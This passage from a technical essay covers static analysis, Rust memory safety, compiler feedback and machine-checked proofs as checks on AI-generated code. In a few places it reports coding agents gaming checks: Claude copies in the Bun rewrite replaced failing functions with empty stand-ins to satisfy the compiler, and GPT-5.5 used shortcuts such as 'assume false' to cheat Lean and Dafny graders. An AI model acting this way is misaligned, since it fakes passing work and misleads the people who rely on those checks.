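    path = safe_path("/srv/files/" + user, name)
    return open(path).read()
```

`safe_path` resolves the path and stops with an error if it leads outside the user's folder. Taint rules also list sanitizing functions like this one (unrelated to the sanitizers that fuzzers use), and treat their output as clean. If `safe_path` isn't on the list and the analyzer can't read the library's code, it raises a false alarm if it treats the results of unknown functions as tainted. Treating them as clean gives the right result here, but would miss the vulnerability if the function only deleted the first `../`. The developer can add `safe_path` to the list, but the result then depends on whether the developer is right about what the function does.

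Even with a full list, taint analysis makes mistakes about how data moves. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes a Java program that stores a user's input under one key of a table, reads a harmless constant from another key and uses the constant in a system command. Semgrep and CodeQL, an analyzer that runs queries on a database built from the source code, both raised false alarms because they treated whatever came out of the table as tainted once tainted data had gone in. An analysis that follows only copied data would also miss the leak in the clinic's `show_room` function, which uses the secret to choose a message but never copies it.

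Static analyzers can miss many vulnerabilities because they lack the rules to detect them. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested analyzers on known vulnerabilities in software that runs AI agents on a user's computer. CodeQL found 13.8% of them with its own security rules and 75.1% after the researchers added rules for the operations that such software performs. Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%. The researchers had not used the tested vulnerabilities to write the added rules.

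### Why toolmakers accept misses

A sound analyzer has to allow for everything a language feature could do. JavaScript's `eval`, for example, runs any text as code. If a sound analyzer can't determine the text, it has to assume the call might do anything, and the resulting false alarms would make the analyzer useless. A practical analyzer may instead treat `eval` as doing nothing.

In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits and colleagues wrote that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that didn't make unsound choices on purpose. They call an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately leaves out a few features that experts know about. They also want researchers to state what they left out and measure the effect. For example, a JavaScript analysis that is sound except for `eval` gives only a weak guarantee, because nearly every large JavaScript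 program calls `eval`.

Coverity, a commercial analyzer, gave up more than that. Its developers explain in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that it could skip whole functions or files that were hard to analyze. In their experience, users start to ignore a tool when more than 30% of its alarms are false, so they aimed for less than 20%. Users also dismissed real bugs that they didn't understand. One programmer insisted that C allows writing one element past the end of an array, the same error that `i <= 10` causes in the loop above. Coverity dropped some analyses because their reports were too hard to explain, and for many years it didn't report errors in how simultaneous tasks interact.

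*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) counts an alarm as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no action on it, even if the alarm is correct. Google allowed up to 10% of the alarms shown during code review to be effective false positives, but none of the alarms from checks that stop code from compiling. About once a week, a developer reported that a warning about wrong arguments to a text-formatting function was mistaken. The warning was correct every time, and the reports stopped after the team reworded it. A correct alarm may also not be worth acting on. In a company-wide review in 2009, Google engineers examined 3,954 warnings from an analyzer called FindBugs and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%.

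None of these limits restricts how many bugs a tool may miss. That is reasonable for a company that can release a fix within hours, but Google's engineers note that the trade-off may be very different for aerospace or medical devices. In an airliner, a missed bug can kill people, and testing can't establish the failure rates that regulators want. When a sound analyzer raises no alarm, it has proved that the program lacks certain errors, and engineers may be willing to go through hundreds of false alarms to get that proof.

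A sound analyzer's proof covers only the errors it checks for. Proving that a program never writes outside an array doesn't show whether it lets one user read another's notes. Sound tools also struggle with large programs, several simultaneous threads, third-party libraries and memory that a program requests while it runs, according to GrammaTech's *How Sound Static Analysis Complements Heuristic Analysis*. GrammaTech sells an analyzer that isn't purely sound, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its list fits the reasons that Livshits and colleagues give. Small control programs can avoid most of these features, but a typical web service can't.

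### Misses on real vulnerabilities

Analyzers do well on artificial bugs. Infer, an analyzer from Meta, found 79% of the vulnerabilities in one widely used artificial test set. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tried Infer and five other analyzers on 192 vulnerabilities that people had found in real programs, with 1.15 million lines of code in total. The results depend on what counts as a detection:

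| What counts as a detection | Missed by the best single analyzer | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| An alarm of the right type in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| Any alarm in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| An alarm of the right type in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

Combining analyzers found more vulnerabilities, but it also increased the share of all functions flagged by about 15 percentage points. More advanced analysis wasn't always better. Under the two standards that require an alarm in only one affected function, Flawfinder's text search found about as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL and flagged fewer functions. However, CodeQL never finished analyzing one group of programs, and Lipp and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities in those programs as missed. The tools date from 2018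 to 2020.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested newer releases on 20,000 versions of C and C++ code, half from before a security fix and half from after it. An alarm anywhere in the files that the fix changed counted as a detection. CodeQL's 2026 release flagged 20.7% of the vulnerable versions and 21.3% of the fixed ones. An alarm therefore multiplied the odds that the vulnerability was present by about 0.97, so it was no evidence of a vulnerability. CodeQL's 2021 release had flagged 7.1% and 7.5%, so the newer one raised more alarms without separating the two groups any better. Infer's 2024 release did best, flagging 10.2% of the vulnerable versions and 5.1% of the fixed ones, but it still missed about nine in ten of the vulnerable versions.

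This test is harsh because a fix usually changes a few lines, so an alarm about anything else in the file appears both before and after. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, CodeQL warned of a possible overflow in both versions, while the fix dealt with an empty header in a request. Such an alarm may even point to a different real defect. But the most lenient figures from Lipp and colleagues seem to overstate how well the tools perform, since an unrelated alarm counted as a detection if it was in the right function.

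Sometimes the analyzer doesn't fully analyze the code. Semgrep reported success on all 20,000 versions, yet 79% of the results included messages about code it couldn't parse or rules that timed out.

Whether AI-written code is rated secure can depend on the analyzer. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) ran three analyzers on the same generated Python programs. CodeQL rated 98.8% of them secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. They report that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. They also checked 44 programs by hand and found that each analyzer had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them.

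Some of those misses are debatable. One program described as vulnerable creates a folder wherever its caller specifies, which is dangerous only if the caller passes on untrusted input. A taint analyzer looks for an untrusted source, and a short function on its own may not contain one. The programs also came from older models, such as GPT-4o. But Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used tests that demonstrate each weakness and found even more misses. On a set of 140 tasks, Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Many of these tasks involve weaknesses with no recognizable pattern in the text.

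Lunghi and colleagues also found that a false alarm can lead a model to break working code. In one group of tasks, the instructions required a server to accept connections from any address, which a Semgrep rule warns against. The prompt told the models to put the task first, but in 79 of 83 cases they followed the warning and removed the required setting. Other programs then couldn't reach the server, though a benchmark scored by Semgrep would have shown an improvement.

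### Most alarms are false when defects are rare

Suppose one function in 100 has a defect, and an analyzer flags 80% of the defective functions and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 functions, 100 are defective, and the analyzer flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. So 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are real.

An analyzer that is right about 95% of harmless functions can still be wrong in six alarms out of seven. To meet Coverity's target with the same detection rate, it could flag only 20 of the 9,900 harmless functions, or 0.2%. The need to eliminate hundreds of false alarms explains much of the pressure to give up soundness, because the easiest way to do so is to stop reporting doubtful cases.

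Most static analysis warnings on real projects can be false alarms. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) collected 364 warnings about memory errors that CodeQL, Infer and Cppcheck had raised on the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the video library Libav. Two people examined each warning and found that 45 (12%) were real bugs. The work took about 100 person-hours, or more than two hours for each real bug.

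### Language models that sort alarms

Language models can filter out some false alarms. Xiong and Zhang tested this on a public set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,325 of them harmless. Between them, four static analyzers flagged more than 92% of the harmless programs. Coding agents then read the code and judged each alarm, and the best combination of agent and model left 6.3% of the harmless programs flagged.

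These programs are artificial and had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. To check for this, Xiong and Zhang tested Claude Sonnet 4 on C and C++ alarms that dated from after its training data ended. An agent running the model recognized 95.5% of the false alarms, compared with 36.4% when the model answered a single prompt without exploring the code. The agent's precision was also 95.5%, so about one in 22 of the alarms it dismissed was real.

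Other filters have lost far more. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 848 possible vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents and compared several filters with the researchers' own review:

| Filter | Remaining alarms that are real | Real vulnerabilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that remove two harmless patterns | 41.9% | 99.7% |
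| Model that reads the lines around the dangerous call | 60.0% | 90.5% |
| Model that reads the whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% |

The model that read whole functions was 6.5 points more precise than the one that read only nearby lines, but it dismissed more than a third of the real vulnerabilities. In a separate set of 433 possible private data leaks, it missed 5 or 6 of the 22 real ones. The researchers decided to review every case by hand.

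Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how many alarms the team would check without the filter. In the example with 10,000 functions, a filter that dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones leaves about 122 of the 575 alarms, and 72 of those (59%) are real. A team with time to check only 122 alarms would find 72 real defects with the filter, compared with about 17 without it. A team that would have checked all 575 misses eight real defects because of the filter, and it won't notice because nobody looks at dismissed alarms.

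Fewer real bugs may be lost if the model doesn't make the final decision. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a model writes a harness, which is code that calls the suspicious function under realistic conditions. Eva, an analyzer for C that can use ranges like those in the loop example, then determines whether the error is still possible. With four different models, this method dismissed none of 40 confirmed bugs and removed 64–68% of the false alarms it could resolve. By the rule of three, it could still dismiss up to 7.5% of real bugs, and a harness that leaves out a realistic condition could hide a bug. The weakest model left 47 of the 160 false alarms unresolved, while GPT-5.5 left one.

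Models can also write the analyzer's rules, which could fill the gaps that cause so many misses. As *TyPatch* (2026) explains, a system called IRIS has a model propose sources and sinks for CodeQL, and other systems turn the patch for an old bug into a rule that finds similar ones. *KNighter* (2025) used the second approach on the Linux kernel and found 92 previously unknown bugs, which were 4.3 years old on average. The kernel's developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. A person can read such a rule before using it, and an analyzer can then apply it to millions of lines without running the model again. But a rule drawn from an old patch finds repeats of a known mistake, and a missing authorization check specific to one program may not resemble any earlier patch.

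## Type systems and memory-safe languages as checkers of generated code

A type checker is a static analyzer that comes with the programming language. In languages such as Rust, Java and Go, the compiler won't produce a program until the code passes. The check usually takes seconds on a small program, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

A type is a kind of value, such as text or a whole number. The checker verifies that every operation gets values of the types it requires. This Rust program has two mistakes (`u32` is a type of whole number):

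```rust
fn order_total(price: u32, quantity: u32) -> u32 {
    price + quantity
}

fn main() {
    println!("{}", order_total(5, "3"));
}
```

The compiler rejects the program because `"3"` is text. If the developer changes it to `3`, the program compiles and prints 8, although three items at $5 cost $15. The compiler accepts the mistake because adding two numbers is legal and the types don't require this function to multiply.

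A type system is sound if no program that passes the checker ever applies an operation to a value of the wrong type. Proofs of soundness usually show first that a well-typed program has either finished or can take another step, and then that it is still well-typed after that step. So the program never gets stuck on a meaningless operation, whatever its input. Some popular languages don't offer this guarantee. The designers of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, gave up soundness for convenience.

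Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker that always finishes must reject some correct programs. Rust rejects `let n: u32 = if true { 5 } else { "five" };` even though the faulty branch never runs. Such rejections take less work to resolve than a false alarm about a possible vulnerability, because the error message identifies the line and the developer can usually rewrite it in minutes.

### Buffer overflows and use after free

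The loop that wrote to `a[10]` in a ten-element array caused a buffer overflow. An attacker who controls what the program writes there may be able to replace neighboring data, such as the address of the code that runs next, and so take over the program.

The other classic memory error is use after free. Suppose one part of a C program stores a user's name in a block of memory, frees the block and keeps its address. Another part then gets the same block and stores a password in it. If the first part uses the old address to print the name, it prints the password instead. Microsoft and Google have both attributed about 70% of their serious vulnerabilities to memory errors.

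Python and Java prevent out-of-bounds array access and use after free while the program runs. They check every array index, and a garbage collector frees memory only when the program can no longer reach it. The collector takes time and memory, which is one reason operating systems still contain so much C and C++. Rust has no garbage collector. Its compiler rules out use after free before the program runs, but most index checks still happen at run time. A bad index causes a panic, which normally stops the program before it can overwrite anything. An attacker who can trigger a panic may still be able to take a service offline.

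### Ownership and borrowing

Every value in Rust has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, written `&`. The compiler enforces two rules:

- A reference can't outlive the value it refers to.
- While one reference can change a value, no other reference to that value can be in use.

This program breaks the first rule:

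```rust
fn main() {
    let latest: &String;
    {
        let note = String::from("Buy milk");
        println!("Saving {}", note);
        latest = &note;
    }

    println!("Latest note: {}", latest);
}
```

`note` owns the text, and `latest` borrows it. The inner block ends on line 7, so `note` goes out of scope and Rust frees the text. Line 9 would then read freed memory through `latest`, a dangling reference. The compiler rejects the program, reporting that `note` does not live long enough. To fix this, the developer can declare `latest` as a `String` and write `latest = note`, which moves ownership of the text to `latest`. The text then stays in memory until the end of `main`.

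The second rule rejects some harmless code. A function can't hold changeable references to the first and second elements of a list at the same time, because the compiler treats each as borrowing the whole list.

### What "unsafe" leaves to the reviewer

Rust's standard library gets around that restriction with `split_at_mut`, a function that divides a list into two parts that code can change independently. The compiler can't verify that the parts don't overlap, so the library's developers put the division in an `unsafe` block. Code in such a block can perform a few operations that Rust forbids elsewhere, such as following a raw pointer (a plain memory address) or calling a C function. The compiler's other checks still apply, but a person has to verify that these operations are harmless.

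A reviewer can find these blocks by searching for `unsafe`, but may also need to read the code around them. For example, `split_at_mut` is safe only because ordinary code just before the block checks that the dividing point lies within the list.

In 2018, Ralf Jung and colleagues published RustBelt, a machine-checked proof that well-typed programs in a simplified version of Rust have no undefined behavior if they don't use `unsafe`. Undefined behavior is any operation to which the language assigns no meaning, such as reading freed memory. They also defined the conditions a library that uses `unsafe` internally must meet so that safe code can't misuse it, and proved that several important standard libraries meet them. The proof leaves out some language features, the actual compiler, and the thousands of libraries that nobody has verified.

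Rust's standard library still contains mistakes. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes several that an AI-powered scanner at Microsoft found, including cases where safe code can trigger undefined behavior. The faulty `unsafe` code relied on other code not panicking, on users' functions being correct, or on the underlying system. For example, a sorting routine has to stay within the list's bounds even if the caller's comparison function returns contradictory results. Earlier, at Georgia Tech, Bae and others built Rudra, an analyzer that scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs.

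Counts of memory-safety CVEs can make Rust look worse than it is. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, argues that Rust and C/C++ developers treat potential memory-safety vulnerabilities differently. Rust developers consider a library buggy if safe code could cause a memory error by using it, even if no known program does so. Many standard C functions corrupt memory when a caller passes the wrong arguments, and C programmers consider that the caller's mistake.

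### The evidence from Android

Google has been writing more and more of the new code in Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. In 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, according to Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*. Google also compared Rust directly with C and C++:

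| Measure | Result for Rust | What Google compared |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | About 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 | Android's Rust code and its historical data for C and C++ |
| Rollbacks (undoing a change after merging it) | About a quarter of the C++ rate | Medium and large changes |
| Time in code review | About 25% less | Changes by Google's Android developers |
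| Revisions before merging | About 20% fewer | Changes of similar size |

The figure of 0.2 per million lines is very uncertain because it rests on a single vulnerability in about five million lines, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF that Google fixed before release. But if the true rate were 0.95, Google would have had only a 5% chance of finding one or none, and even that rate is about 1,000 times lower than the one for C and C++. A bigger problem is that Android's Rust code is newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to find its flaws. If they had missed nine out of ten, the density would still be 500 times lower. The choice of developers or components seems unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

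Judging by the figures, `unsafe` code also seems less dangerous than its name implies. About 4% of Android's Rust code, about 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks. If those lines had vulnerabilities at the same rate as Android's C and C++, Google would have expected about 200.

The rollback and review figures are weaker evidence about the language. Google limited the comparison to its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, and grouped changes by size. But it didn't assign languages at random, so developers who chose Rust may have been more careful to begin with. Differences between components may matter even more, because a change to an old C++ component that many other parts depend on is more likely to break something than a change of the same size to a new Rust component. Rust's rollback rate has stayed lower as its use has overtaken that of C++, so a few enthusiasts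 are less likely to explain the difference. Vander Stoep suspects that the team's growing expertise in Rust explains much of the improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024.

### Blocking type errors as the model writes

A language model writes code one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a checker for a subset of TypeScript that can intervene at each token:

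1. The model picks a next token.
2. The checker determines whether the program so far, with that token added, can still become a complete well-typed program.
3. If it can't, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks again.

In one example, the model had written this much of a function:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
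```

`parseInt` requires text, but `num` is a number. Without the checker, the model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. The checker searched for operations that turn a number into text and found `.toString()`. It blocked the comma, and the model completed the function correctly.

On two sets of short programming problems, this method reduced compilation errors by an average of 75% and 52% across six models. Enforcing only syntax would have removed at most 9% and 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% of its previous value, because many programs that compile still fail their tests. For example, only 15 of Gemma 2 27B's 636 programs for the first set failed to compile, but about 30% failed their tests. The share that passed rose more, by 37%, when the task was to repair code that hadn't compiled.

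The experiment used the method only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile, so part of the improvement may come from the second attempt. The method can also lead a model to write nonsense. When the checker stopped CodeLlama from calling a function that didn't exist, the model wrote a long chain of conversions and never finished. The models tested had at most 34 billion parameters and are now old. Developers can't readily use the method with most commercial models, because it requires access to the probabilities of individual tokens.

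### Compiler errors as feedback

Coding agents normally run the compiler on finished code, read the errors and try again. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving models a compiler reduced erroneous solutions from 948 to 334.

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on harder tasks in Rust, including translating C libraries. In one example, a model's function kept a reference to the beginning of a message, deleted that part and then used the reference, which breaks the second borrowing rule. After receiving the compiler's error, the model changed the function to copy the text before deleting it.

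Across seven models and two tasks, 65.9% of outputs failed to compile when the models got no feedback, compared with 20.7% when they were given the compiler errors and could revise. A new method reduced the failure rate to 13.1% by checking the code while the model was still generating it. The method fills in the missing parts of the unfinished program with placeholders, runs the ordinary compiler, and restarts the model with the error message if the code can no longer be completed. It works with commercial models because it doesn't need token probabilities.

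Feedback makes the code better, but it also makes successful compilation weaker evidence that the code is correct. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the translation task show both effects:

| | No feedback | Feedback during and after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that compile | 48.2% | 97.4% |
| Outputs that pass the tests | 32.0% | 62.3% |
| Wrong outputs that compile | 24% | 93% |

The last row is the false acceptance rate *a* from the first section, calculated from the other two rows and counting outputs that fail the tests as wrong. Without feedback, knowing that an output compiles multiplies the odds that it is correct by about 4.2. With feedback, it multiplies them by only about 1.07, because the model has already fixed most of the errors the compiler can detect. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) similarly found that feedback produced code that passed every test in only 12–15% of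 cases for six of ten types of compilation error.

Agents can also satisfy the compiler without writing working code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. At one point the code had about 16,000 compiler errors, and when asked to make it compile, the agents replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, says the problem stopped within hours of a change to the reviewing agents' instructions.

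### Translating old code into Rust

Translating an old C program to Rust could remove its memory errors, but only if the translation uses safe Rust. C2Rust, a tool that translates by fixed rules, produces code that *ORBIT* (2026) describes as "saturated with unsafe blocks". That code compiles, but the compiler guarantees memory safety for little of it. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and Shokri, 2026) adds that tools that translate one function at a time can miss mismatches between functions.

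Agents now do much better. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) translated six interpreters (programs that run other programs) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Their system removes features from the C program until a minimal version remains, translates that version, then restores the features step by step, testing each stage. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed at most 11 brief human interventions.

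All six translations passed every test the system had been given, but only 62–92% of the tests it hadn't been given. The type checker couldn't catch these failures, since code can be memory-safe and still run a program incorrectly. For a security test, Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into the C version of a JavaScript interpreter and translated it to Rust. The Rust version had none of the memory errors among them, such as buffer overflows and uses after free.

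The old program can serve as a test oracle for its translation. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used AI to rewrite giflib, a library that reads GIF images, while keeping its speed, and that the work still needed human oversight. But differential testing can't show what the new version should do where the old one has a memory error.

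Bun's translation is much larger, at about 780,000 lines of Rust. Sumner reports that it passed the whole test suite on every platform before the merge, and that the team has since fixed the 19 known regressions. About 4% of the code is in `unsafe` blocks, the same share as in Android. Bun relies on large C and C++ libraries, so some of those blocks will remain.

One bug that compiled shows the risk at that boundary. The translated code passed a C library the address of an object and asked the library to close the object later. Rust freed the object as soon as its owner went out of scope, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. A second copy of Claude caught the bug in review. Another bug was in Bun's own `unsafe` code. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains that a function returned a reference without tying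 it to the data's owner, so safe code could read the data after Rust had freed it.

### The file function in Rust

The function from the first section takes two lines in Rust, and neither is `unsafe`:

```rust
fn read_user_file(user: &str, name: &str) -> std::io::Result<String> {
    let path = format!("/srv/files/{user}/{name}");
    std::fs::read_to_string(path)
}
```

The program compiles, but Alice can still read Bob's notes by asking for `../bob/notes.txt`. The program accesses only memory it is allowed to, and its types don't distinguish the paths Alice may read from those she may not. The Python version was memory-safe too. Kobzol gives a similar example of an error that can happen in any language, a missing check that only administrators can open a dashboard.

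A developer can use types to enforce part of the rule. Suppose only one function can create values of a new type, `UserPath`, and that function resolves the path and checks that it lies inside the user's folder. If `read_user_file` accepts only a `UserPath`, the compiler rejects any call that passes it an unchecked name. A reviewer then has to verify the check in one place instead of at every call. But a coding agent can bypass the check by calling `std::fs::read_to_string` directly, so the team also needs to forbid such calls elsewhere in the program.

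## Machine-checked proofs and the specifications they depend on

The `UserPath` type lets a compiler enforce one rule about paths. A type check is a simple form of proof, and more elaborate forms can cover any rule that someone can state in logic. Checking a proof clearly takes less work than finding one. Finding a proof can take years, but checking it is mechanical because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules.

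Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used machine-checked proofs to run code from strangers. An operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants the kernel to run a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the program. Necula developed the idea further a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The host doesn't have to use cryptography, consult anyone else, or trust the program's author.

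### How a verifier checks a loop

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This method adds the numbers from 0 to `n`, and closely follows an example that Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, use to explain the language:

```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  total := 0;
  while i < n
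    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant total == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    total := total + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line (the precondition) and the `ensures` line (the postcondition) form the method's contract. The two loop invariants are facts that must hold each time the program reaches the loop's test. The verifier doesn't run the method. It turns these conditions into formulas and has an automatic solver prove them:

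1. The invariants hold at the start. Both variables are 0, the precondition gives 0 ≤ *n*, and 0 = 0 · 1/2.
2. Each round preserves them. If the total was *i*(*i* + 1)/2, adding *i* + 1 makes it (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next *i*. The round runs only if *i* < *n*, so the next *i* is at most *n*.
3. They imply the postcondition. The loop stops when *i* ≥ *n*, and the first invariant says *i* ≤ *n*, so *i* = *n* and the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.
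4. The loop stops, because *n* − *i* falls by one each round and can't go below zero.

This covers every `n` at once. But if the developer leaves out the first invariant, step 3 fails and Dafny rejects a method that works. A rejection can therefore mean that the program is wrong or just that a hint is missing, and much of verification is finding the right hints.

Dafny's users have to trust its solver, which is a large program. Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs, relies on a small kernel that checks every step. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, points out that users can also export a proof and check it independently.

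### What proofs cost before AI, and what they missed

seL4 is a small operating system kernel with a proof that its C code does what its specification says. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, reports 7,500 verified lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. About twelve of those went into verifying the kernel itself, which is a person-year for every 600 lines or so. (A message on the seL4 mailing list describes 25 as an older, raw figure and recommends a 2014 paper instead.)

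Verified code did very well in tests of C compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they built that generates random programs for differential testing of C compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. This included CompCert, which has a proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. But six processor-years of testing found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, while all the other compilers had errors in theirs.

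The wrong code CompCert generated came from the parts without a proof. For instance, `-1 <= (1 && x)` is always true, because the right side is 0 or 1, but CompCert's unverified front end compiled it as false. Another problem was that the specification of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate invalid instructions without violating its proof, though the next tool in the chain rejected them.

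Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found the same pattern in three research systems that keep data consistent across several machines. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside a request |
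| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, a tool reported any program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | An assertion checked the wrong variable, so it was always true |

A search of more than eight months found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the machines agree. A sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and I see no better explanation than the proofs for finding none in the verified systems.

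The other specification bug is more debatable. One system made sure that a repeated request took effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification, because its specification didn't cover repeated requests. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

### Proofs written by agents

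AI models have made proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked them to write, for each one, a program and a proof that the program meets it. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and models usually got five attempts.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
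|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

An easier task is to restore the missing hints in 782 finished Dafny programs. The best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% in 2026. Their system returns the verifier's errors to the model for up to 20 attempts. The system also solved 56.4% of 250 programming-contest problems, where the model had to write the program as well, and 28% of the 50 hardest. A single attempt by GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of the 250.

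Whole projects are harder, because a change in one file can break proofs in others. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from real software. With 90 minutes for each, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 projects. Its median project had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates are probably out of date.

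Agents also try to cheat. In Dafny, `assume false` makes everything after it provable, and `ensures true` is a postcondition that any program meets. Whoever checks the proof has to forbid such shortcuts and keep their own copy of the specification, as Necula and Lee's kernel does with its policy. Ye and colleagues' grader rejected GPT-5.5's attempts for cheating on 14% of the specifications the model left unsolved.

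The most impressive example is probably lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Ten agents wrote it and proved it in Lean, according to kirancodes.me. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the work took about a week and that the proof is 32,000 lines long. At seL4's overall pace of 8,000 lines of proof per person-year, a proof of that length would have taken four person-years, though lines of proof about such different programs aren't really equivalent.

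jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million fuzzing executions on lean-zip, which found no memory errors in the application's own code. The fuzzing did find two bugs outside the proofs, which a Hacker News discussion describes. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime that every compiled Lean program uses, and the other was a bug in an archive parser that nobody had verified.

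Most AI-written software still has no proof. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. As of February 2026, nobody was verifying it. Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, is helping to verify both the messaging app Signal's protocol and its Rust implementation (Lean FRO, 2026).

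### Proving the wrong thing

However cheap proofs become, someone has to judge whether the specification says what they meant. This Dafny method passes verification:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires only that the output be in order, and an empty list is in order, so the proof is valid even though the method throws away the user's data. Adding `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)` fixes this, like the second check in `sort_is_right`. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs can still accept a wrong program if the specification is too weak.

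Experts often make mistakes in specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents audit CLEVER, a set of 161 small Lean tasks with human-written specifications. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Another 13 task descriptions had more than one defensible reading. The best agent proved a correct implementation for 92.3% of the tasks with sound specifications. So on small tasks like these, the specification now seems to be a bigger source of error than the proof. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their solved tasks and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were bad translations.

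Even a correct specification can leave out something users need. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified programs on the original contest tests, and only 38 passed. The other 89 all ran out of time or memory rather than giving a wrong answer. Their specifications didn't cover speed, and a slow program is often easier to prove correct. Part of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python.

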